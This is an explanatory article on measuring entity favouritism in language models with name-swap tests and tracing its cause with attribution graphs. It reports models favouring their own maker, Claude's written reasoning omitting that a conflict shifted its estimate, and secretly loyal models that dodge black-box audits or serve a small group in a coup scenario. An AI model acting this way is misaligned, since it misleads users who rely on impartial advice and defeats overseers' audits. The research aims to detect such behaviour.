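# Using attribution graphs to explain why a language model favours one entity

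## Favouritism toward one entity and how name-swap tests detect it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes treat one company, person or state better than similar ones. Researchers can detect this by changing the name in a prompt (the text a user gives the model) and comparing the answers. To find the cause, they have to look inside the model, for example with an attribution graph, a partial map of the internal steps behind a single output.

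*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear example of a name-swap test. In one prompt, a user who is thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Another prompt is identical except that it names OpenAI. The answers should agree, because the chance of a market-wide crash doesn't depend on which company the user is considering. But Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was, on average, 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others (OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI). A lower estimate in effect encourages the user to invest. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such gap in favour of OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned about 1.2 points against Google.

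### Favouritism, principals and secret loyalty

An entity here is any named person, company, state or other organisation that a prompt can mention. A model shows favouritism when it consistently treats one entity better than comparable entities in otherwise identical prompts. This definition covers only behaviour, so a model can show favouritism without anyone having wanted it to. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) study nearly the same thing in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, under the name "entity-perception bias".

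A principal is the actor whose interests a model advances. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. It defines a secret loyalty as an intentionally caused, undisclosed disposition to advance one principal's interests, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. The public and competitors can criticise a loyalty that a developer writes into its published rules for the model, but not a secret one. Favouritism may be a symptom of secret loyalty, but it is a much weaker finding. A LessWrong discussion of how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats notes that subtly favouring an entity is a long way from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf.

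*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises the political worry that secretly loyal AI systems could appear to serve the law and the public while working for a small group. This could happen on a large scale, because a whole AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems. The paper also describes how a company's leader could have each generation of AI systems build the loyalty into the next, until it reached the military.

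### A few facts about language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and generates one token at a time. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds something back.

A layer has two main components, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the position where the answer begins can use a company name from two sentences earlier. The MLP works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. Much of what a model has learned about particular names, such as that Anthropic makes Claude, seems to enter the residual stream through the MLPs.

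After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which has a handy consequence for any two tokens:

$$\text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" scores one point above "no", the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write "yes" as "no", whatever the other tokens' scores.

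Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to change how it behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Researchers have also used it to give models a loyalty on purpose.

### How the test works

A name-swap test changes only the entity's name and measures the change in the model's answer. The hard part is choosing the replacement names. These matched controls should be entities of the same kind and of similar fame, because comparing a famous firm with an obscure one mostly measures fame. *Value Leakage* uses rival AI companies. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, varies fame deliberately. It keeps the text of a web page fixed and replaces the brand with one that is better known (at least twice as popular), less known (at most half as popular) or invented.

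Spelling also matters because it affects how many tokens a name splits into. Of the 60 personal names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), 44 split into more than one token. A one-token name isn't quite comparable with a four-token name, so the audit includes pairs matched for how common the names are. It also swaps nonsense words and institutions to check the test itself.

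A name-swap test changes only the name in the prompt, and the name must have no bearing on the correct answer. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that a model could read the investment prompt as a question about Anthropic's own prospects, which would make the name relevant. They therefore wrote another question, in which the user quotes a social media post that merely tags a company, then asks how likely it is that *any* company will reach artificial general intelligence with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave a figure about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic.

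The tester then repeats the comparison with different wordings. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate of a crash for Anthropic by 3.5 and 3.7 points in two phrasings of the investment question, but by only 0.1 in another. A tester who tried only that last phrasing would have missed the effect. The kind of question matters even more. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), the brand a model usually names for a category makes up 89% of its answers when asked to name one, but only 31% when asked to pick one.

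When a prompt lists several options, a name-swap test also has to vary their order, because an entity that always comes first could look like a favourite for that reason alone. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that a product's place in the list accounted for 6.5% of the variation in models' rankings, and brand for 1.2%.

The measurement itself is the preference margin, the logit of a favourable answer minus the logit of an unfavourable one. Write $m(e)$ for the margin with the entity's name in the prompt and $m(c_1), \dots, m(c_n)$ for the margins with the $n$ controls. Then

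$$\text{asymmetry} = m(e) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(c_i)$$

A positive asymmetry means that the model leans further toward the favourable answer for this entity than for the average control. Because the margin varies from name to name, the asymmetry is evidence of favouritism only if it is large compared with the spread among the controls.

The companies and numbers in this example are invented. In the prompt, a town needs payroll software and a company has sent a bid that meets every requirement. The model has to answer yes or no to whether the town should accept the bid. The entity under test is Halden.

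| Company (invented) | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Control A | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Control B | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Control C | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Control D | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Control E | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The controls average 1.0, so the asymmetry is 1.4. The model favours "yes" by odds of about 11 to 1 for Halden and 2.7 to 1 for a typical control. The controls' standard deviation is about 0.27, which puts Halden roughly five standard deviations above their mean. If the controls had instead scored −0.6, 2.6, 0.1, 2.2 and 0.7, their mean and the asymmetry would be the same, but Halden would be only about one standard deviation above the mean. The result would then not support any conclusion, since one of the controls would also score higher than Halden.

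Five controls are also rather few, because Halden would rank first among the six companies one time in six even if nothing set it apart. Reducing that chance to one in twenty by rank alone takes nineteen controls.

Many commercial models don't expose their logits, and many useful answers run to paragraphs, so testers sample answers instead. Betley and colleagues drew 1,000 answers for each company and wording and compared the averages. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, count how often a decision flips when a detail that should be irrelevant changes. Their benchmark has 3,000 short cases in ten fields such as lending and hiring. A third of the cases swap names or other demographic details, and the rest swap credentials or phrasing. A flip rate is easy to compute, but it counts changes in either direction, so on its own it can't show which name the model favoured.

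### What one asymmetry leaves open

If Halden's 1.4 holds up across wordings, the model might have a dedicated pathway, a set of features that responds to Halden and causes its favourable treatment across tasks, from payroll bids to news summaries. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on few inputs and that we can often give a meaning, such as "legal language". If somebody had trained the model to serve Halden, a dedicated pathway is the result we would most expect, though an accident in the training data could plausibly produce one too.

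Another possibility is diffuse association, where the favour comes from many general features, such as fame or quality, that other entities also activate. Halden, for example, might appear next to words like "reliable" in the training data. Chu and Hou's experiments fit this explanation well. When they listed one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications, three models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But a customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. Recognition seems to act as a tiebreaker in these experiments, and presumably any well-known brand would benefit.

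Associations can also hurt an entity. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of cases normally and in 27.2% when its instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike considers unintended negative associations a plausible cause but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

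The favour might also attach to a role that the entity fills. Claude's lean toward Anthropic could be a lean toward "my maker", in which case it would move to another company if Claude took that company to be its maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a line in the instructions that gave a model a true or false identity had a very large effect on which company's model it preferred, which is evidence that roles matter. Inside the model, a role-based favour could be as concentrated as a dedicated pathway, but it would be tied to the role rather than the name.

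The test can also be flawed. The controls may be poorly matched, the name may carry real information about the right answer, or the model may be unstable. Basu and Chakraborty checked for instability with 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of decisions flipped. Swaps of personal names and other demographic details had lower flip rates than that in all ten of their fields, so those flips alone are hard to distinguish from noise. Control conditions can also introduce new differences. An invented name removes the "real brand" cue along with the brand, and *The Popular Get More Popular* acknowledges that a real brand with an invented product may be an odd input for a model.

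### Why more prompts often don't settle it

Further tests can rule some of this out. Betley and colleagues had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, grade answers labelled with the names of different models, although a single model had written them all. Each agent favoured answers labelled with its own company's models, though Codex did so on only one of two sets of questions. When the researchers asked the agents directly to rate the models' capabilities, the ratings didn't match these preferences. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the explanation that each agent favoured its own company's models because it judged them to be better.

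The remaining explanations predict much the same behaviour. A dedicated pathway should help Halden on many unrelated tasks, but so should a general reputation for reliability. Better controls would help, but no control matches in every respect, and a test of whether Claude favours Anthropic must also separate the company's name from its role as Claude's maker. A tester can tell Claude that another company built it, but if Claude still favours Anthropic, the favour could be tied to the name, or one line of instructions could have failed to override what the model learned in training.

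Name swaps are most informative when the tester already knows whom to suspect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favour one politician and then substituted others. One version, trained without counterexamples about other politicians, also favoured the substitute in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly when the substitute was politically close to the intended politician. This suggests loyalty to a category, which the swap revealed without examining the model's internals. But Lamerton and Roger knew which politician to test because they had chosen the politician themselves. When the auditor did not know, none of their five fixed questioning techniques detected the loyalty in any of the trained models.

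Asking the model for its reasons does not help much either. On the investment question, Claude's written reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but almost never mentioned that the conflict had shifted the estimate.

Even a large study can detect favouritism without explaining it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompt templates. They found strong evidence that models from four of the companies go easier on their own maker. They say their data do not show why, but they offer three hypotheses: the company intended it, the company caused it incidentally, or the model developed the goal by itself.

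Those hypotheses concern where the favouritism came from, not how it works inside the model. Deliberate training could produce favouritism that runs through general features like "trustworthy", and a quirk of the data could produce a narrow pathway that nobody intended. Evidence about the mechanism therefore bears on intent only indirectly. But it can show whether the parts of the model that make "yes" more likely for Halden respond to that name alone, to any famous company, or to whichever company fills a certain role, which the name swaps leave open.

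## How an attribution graph is built: the Michael Jordan example

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. It traces the token's score backwards through the model to the words of the prompt, showing what raised or lowered the score at each step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their 18-layer research model gives "basketball" a 65% probability of coming next, "golf" about 7% and "football" 2%.

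A graph for "basketball" has to separate the name's contribution from that of the rest of the sentence. This prompt doesn't involve favouritism, but a graph explaining why Halden, the invented payroll company, gets a "yes" more readily than its competitors would have to make the same separation.

### Features and the transcoder

An MLP computes with neurons, thousands of small units that each produce one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore trace features instead, which they find by training a second network called a transcoder.

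A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using features instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders also find features, but they learn only to reproduce the model's activity at one point, so they show which concepts are present there without replacing the computation that produced them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) supplied the core of the tracing procedure. Ameisen and colleagues extended the procedure to a cross-layer transcoder, where each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

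Write $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and one token position. The encoder turns it into feature activations:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature. Multiplied by the residual stream, it gives a number that is large when the stream points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU sets the number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The decoder then estimates the MLP's output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

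$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error of these estimates plus a penalty for having many active features:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\left\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\|a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, the penalty roughly measures the number of active features rather than the sum of their strengths. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token.

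Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each passing on the same information. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the real model goes through those steps, it leaves them out.

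### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy of the original, since an error in an early layer feeds into every later layer. Even the largest version matched the original's top token on only about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the rough copy in two ways.

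It adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. It also reuses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators recorded when the original model ran on the same prompt. The attention patterns are how much each position draws on each earlier one. The normalisation denominators are the numbers the model divides the residual stream by to keep its scale steady before passing it to a layer.

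The local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however large they are, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is any good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can differ from it elsewhere. The two models may respond differently if someone changes a feature.

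Freezing the attention patterns and denominators makes the effect of one feature on the input of another linear, so it can be calculated by multiplying by a constant. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what attention carried from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- Output nodes are candidate next tokens, here "basketball", "golf", "football" and so on. The graph includes enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.
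- Feature nodes are the active features, one node for each position where a feature is active.
- Embedding nodes are the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes are the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error node ends there unexplained.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source implementation that uses the same Michael Jordan prompt as its demonstration. It can also trace back from the difference between two logits, so a researcher could use the logits of "yes" and "no" to trace the preference margin itself.

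The edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activity. If a "Jordan" feature has an activation of 3 and its $w$ to a basketball feature is 0.2 (both invented numbers), the edge weighs 0.6. For two features, $w$ comes from the vectors the transcoder has learned:

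$$w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell\to t}\;W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source writes the decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ into layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ (a Jacobian, or table of derivatives) carries this vector from the source's position to the target's, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention. The encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ then measures how much of the resulting vector points in the target's direction. The sum covers every layer that the source writes to before the target reads.

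These edges account for all of a feature's input. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, and the encoder is linear, so its response to the total equals the sum of its responses to the parts. Before JumpReLU applies its threshold, a feature's input is therefore

$$h_t=\sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

with $s$ running over all the nodes that feed into $t$. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on the same identity for models that take images as well as text. It also makes the graph fairly cheap to compute. As Hanna and colleagues explain, a single backward pass through the model gives the exact weight of every edge into a given node. Older methods either switched features off one at a time, which takes a separate run for each, or settled for approximations.

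### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the nodes that matter, it isn't enough to look at the edges into the output, because much of a node's effect may pass through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $\bar{A}$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Its square contains the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

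$$B=\bar{A}+\bar{A}^2+\bar{A}^3+\cdots=(I-\bar{A})^{-1}-I$$

This small version of the graph uses invented numbers. The "basketball" output gets 0.5 of its input from a basketball feature, 0.3 from a "say a sport" feature and 0.2 directly from a name feature. The basketball feature gets 0.8 of its input from the name feature and 0.2 from an error node. The "say a sport" feature gets 0.9 from a feature for the word "sport" and 0.1 from the same error node.

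| Node | Direct share of "basketball" input | Total influence on "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| Name feature | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 |
| Basketball feature | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "Say a sport" feature | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| "Sport" feature | 0 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 |

The name has the weakest of the three direct edges but the most influence overall. A real graph has several output nodes, so a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities. "Basketball" has a probability of 65%, so influence on it makes up most of the weight in that average.

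Because the calculation drops minus signs, influence measures the size of a node's effect but not its direction. A feature that lowers Halden's "yes" can rank as high as one that raises it. Anyone looking for favour can use influence to decide which nodes to examine, but then has to check the signed edges.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

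In the table above, the 80% rule would keep the top three nodes and drop the "sport" feature, even though that feature supplies nearly all the input to "say a sport". Five nodes are too few for pruning to make sense, but the same thing can happen in a large graph when many weak features each contribute a little. If favour toward an entity came from dozens of weak associations, pruning could remove many of them and make the few strong, name-specific features look more important than they are.

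### Labels and supernodes

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, which people then have to interpret. They label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, while those in late layers often promote particular words and get labels like "say a sport". The features in between tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

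Researchers then group features that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the model has to produce an acronym, and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three features are grouped into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but found none good enough for all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

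Researchers have to use judgement when grouping features, and their choices can affect conclusions about favouritism. If a researcher puts "Halden" features and "well-known software firm" features in one box labelled "Halden", the diagram will look like a dedicated pathway, whereas the same graph might look like diffuse association if they are in separate boxes.

### Two paths to "basketball"

In the simplified Michael Jordan graph, the words "plays" and "sport" make the answer a sport, and the name determines which one. Along one path, "plays" and "sport" activate sport features and then "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports alike. Along the other, the name activates features for discussing basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

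Some groups also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, including the name group and a group that responds to phrases like "sport of". Attention carries these effects to the final position with no other feature in between.

The diagram simplifies what the individual features do. One feature in the basketball group is active on text about the game, but its edge to the "basketball" output is slightly negative (−0.012). Its edges to "football" (−0.045), "hockey" (−0.041) and "baseball" (−0.038) are more negative, so it seems to help basketball mainly by suppressing the other sports. Favour could work the same way, with a feature that has little effect on "yes" but strongly suppresses "no". This is a good reason to trace the margin between the two logits and not just the logit of the favourable answer.

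The name group is even more mixed. The interactive graph in *Circuit Tracing* lists the inputs to that same basketball feature, and eleven of them belong to the group for the name:

| Researchers' label (lightly reworded) | Layer | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan and other famous Michaels | 4 | 0.055 |
| Jordan as a last name | 1 | 0.041 |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0.039 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0.032 |
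| Jordan (noun) | 1 | 0.032 |
| Jordan | 1 | 0.031 |
| Rhythm or relaxing; also Jordan | 2 | 0.022 |
| Jordan or "conditioner", especially after "air" | 2 | 0.019 |
| The Old West; also Michael Jordan | 4 | 0.013 |
| Famous Michaels | 1 | 0.011 |
| Democracy, in Chinese; also Jordan | 1 | 0.008 |

The eleven edges add up to 0.303. The two features labelled only "Michael Jordan" contribute 0.071, just under a quarter of the total. The rest comes from features that would also activate on other Jordans, other Michaels or air conditioners. Another feature in the group is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

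So a model can respond to one particular person without having a feature specifically for him. "Jordan as a last name" and "famous Michaels" each cover many people, but few people's names activate both. A dedicated pathway for Halden could likewise combine broader features that together respond to Halden and hardly anyone else. A researcher who searched for a single Halden feature and found none therefore couldn't conclude that the favour is diffuse. The researcher would need to test how the whole set of features behaves when other names replace Halden's.

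How finely the features divide also depends on the transcoder, so whether "the Michael Jordan feature" exists depends partly on which transcoder is used. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

### Checking the graph by intervention

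Everything so far describes the local replacement model, so for the real model it is only a hypothesis. A LessWrong post on how cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits demonstrates one way the two can differ. If features A produce features B, and B produce C, the graph can wrongly show A producing C directly and leave B out.

To test a graph, researchers change features in the real model and see whether the effects match. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

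1. Run the model on the prompt and record every MLP output.
2. Choose the features to change, their new activations, and the last layer in which to apply the change.
3. Run the model again. Up to the chosen layer, replace each MLP output with the recorded one, adjusted for what the changed features would now write.
4. After that layer, let the MLPs compute normally, with attention patterns still frozen.

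Using recorded outputs prevents double counting. If the researchers added the change at every layer without using recorded outputs, later MLPs would also react to the changes in earlier ones, and the same effect could be counted twice.

The clearest numbers come from the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG" at 99% probability. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "Group", "DAG" fell to 1% and "ADA", still an acronym but without the G, rose to 85%.

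On the Michael Jordan prompt, they suppressed the name group and the sport group in turn. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller one on the other group, which is what two parallel paths should produce. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name's path also had a large effect.

This is good evidence that the groups matter, but it is coarse. Reversing a feature's sign is a stronger change than switching it off, and Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to use negative values to change the output meaningfully. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. With attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because the edge and the intervention rest on the same linear calculation.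 Effects further along, such as that of the name on the final answer, are more informative.

The experiment also doesn't show that the name group is specific to Jordan. The group contains features for other celebrities, so suppressing it might also disturb answers about them. To support a claim about a pathway dedicated to Jordan, a researcher would have to suppress the same features on prompts about the matched controls and find little change.

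### A known name and an unknown one

Merely recognising a name can change a model's answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan. For Batkin, its response was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

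When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a plain sentence to complete instead of a chat question, it made up the answer that Batkin plays pickleball. Training a model to predict text rewards plausible guesses, and fine-tuning then teaches the chat assistant not to make them. The researchers therefore looked for what suppresses the guess.

In the graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sport still promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. Features generally active on chat prompts feed this group directly, which suggests that declining to answer is the default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features also activates the "can't answer" group. The "unfamiliar name" features get their input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a generic feature for first names, so they too may switch on by default whenever a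 name appears.

The "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive for Jordan. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" group. Familiarity therefore helps the model answer by suppressing the "can't answer" features, separately from any facts about basketball.

The interventions mostly agreed with this account. Strengthening the "known" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude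 that they have found only part of the mechanism. Still, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found something similar with sparse autoencoders. It identified some features that are active almost only on known entities and others that are active almost only on unknown ones, and strengthening a "known" feature made a model more likely to invent facts about a made-up athlete.

In another pair of examples, recognising a name could be enough to make Claude answer even when it didn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for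 Batson. Claude declined to answer about Karpathy when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, and it invented a paper by Batson when they switched the features on.

### Why suppressed features are missing from the graph

An ordinary graph of the Jordan prompt would have shown little or nothing of this. Graphs include only active features, and a feature completely suppressed by another has an activation of zero. Since $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$, all its outgoing edges are also zero. The graph can explain "Basketball" with features for sport and for Jordan, but it has no nodes for the suppressed features that would otherwise have promoted an apology.

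There are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to include in the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looked only at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active on the Batkin prompt, so the researchers could trace the inputs to those same features on the Jordan prompt. This works because even an inactive feature has an input $h_t$, which is the sum of its incoming edges and is below the feature's threshold. Large negative edges show what suppressed the feature.

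Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be central to many future analyses. They also suggest switching off active features to see which inactive ones become active, which doesn't require a pair. A pair can reveal only the suppressed features that its other prompt activates. If Halden's name suppressed features for caution about suppliers, for example, a graph of the Halden prompt alone could miss them, and so could a comparison with a control prompt that suppresses them just as much.

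Familiarity alone could also produce an asymmetry in a name-swap test. If a model recognises Halden but not the controls, the controls' prompts may activate "can't answer" features that make a plain "yes" less likely. The test would then favour Halden even if the model associated nothing good with it. That would be diffuse association, because the "known entity" features also respond to many other names. This effect might partly explain Chu and Hou's skincare results, though Lindsey and colleagues traced factual questions, not recommendations.

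Testers usually estimate an entity's fame from data outside the model, such as how often people search for it. Before comparing Halden with its controls, a researcher could check fame more directly by measuring whether the "known entity" features are about equally active for all of them.

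## Comparing the graphs of two prompts that differ in one name

If the asymmetry of 1.4 for Halden, the invented payroll company, holds across wordings, a researcher can build one attribution graph for the Halden prompt and one for each control, then look for nodes that push harder toward "yes" when the name is Halden. No published study appears to have traced favouritism toward one entity from a measured asymmetry to a validated graph of its cause.

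Some projects have done part of this comparison. In *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* (2026), a hackathon participant ran a name-swap comparison on a model that others had trained to be loyal. The model favoured the target company, but the participant did not examine its internal activity. *How Language Models Learn Taste* follows brand preferences through the stages of training, also without tracing a mechanism. In *LoyalLens*, the developer 2vane compared the internal activity of a loyal model with that of a control model whose training data differed in only about 120 answer tokens. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the residual stream, separated the two models perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. So the training had changed the model's internal activity, but a probe doesn't show which steps lead from a name to a favourable answer.

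### Reducing the favour to one number

A graph explains one number at one token position, so the researcher first needs a prompt where the favour shows up in a single token. A yes-or-no question is one such prompt. For open-ended recommendations, *How Language Models Learn Taste* starts the model's reply with "I'd pick" and reads the probability of each brand that could come next, testing both orders of the brand list. The shortened question needs its own name-swap test, because the favour may disappear when the format changes.

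If the favour lies in the tone of a whole paragraph, there may be no single token whose logit captures it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the same kind of graph but replaces the token's logit with the score of a linear probe, which measures how strongly the residual stream points in a concept's direction at one position. With a probe for approval, a researcher could trace why a summary gets warmer after Halden's name. The result would depend on whether the probe measures approval.

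For the payroll bid, the natural target is the preference margin. A node's weight into the margin is its weight into "yes" minus its weight into "no", so a feature that raises both logits equally contributes nothing. The remaining contributions can still have little to do with the name. For one maths problem in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), the model's mistaken preference came overwhelmingly from internal biases, most notably the marker that opens the text, and hardly at all from the reasoning in the prompt. Such a contribution would probably be about the same for Halden and the controls, so it would mostly cancel when the researcher compares their graphs.

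The two prompts have to match closely for the comparison to work. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts a model's internal state on one input from its state on another. Under its rules, both inputs should share an opening, because the first token of a text tends to have extremely large activations. They should also have the same token at the position being compared, because otherwise the difference partly reflects which token is there. Subtracting "cold dog" from "hot dog" gives words like "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 onward, whereas either phrase alone gives mostly function words. Each result is specific to its pair, so *Contrastive Projection* recommends averaging over several baselines that differ in incidental ways. This is a good reason to build a graph for every control, not just the closest one.

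Names of different lengths cause a further problem, because a node is a feature at a particular position and a longer name shifts every later position. The researcher should either choose control names with the same number of tokens as Halden or line up the positions by hand.

### Splitting each change in two

The margin is the sum of the edges into it:

$$m=\sum_s a_s w_s+\varepsilon+k$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $w_s$ is its weight into the margin, $\varepsilon$ is the total contribution of the error nodes, and $k$ is the sum of the direct contributions of the prompt's tokens and the model's constant terms. The local replacement model reproduces the original logits, so this sum equals the real margin.

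Now take one feature, with activation $a_H$ and weight $w_H$ on the Halden prompt and $a_C$ and $w_C$ on a control's prompt. The change in its contribution is

$$a_Hw_H-a_Cw_C=(a_H-a_C)\,\frac{w_H+w_C}{2}+\frac{a_H+a_C}{2}\,(w_H-w_C)$$

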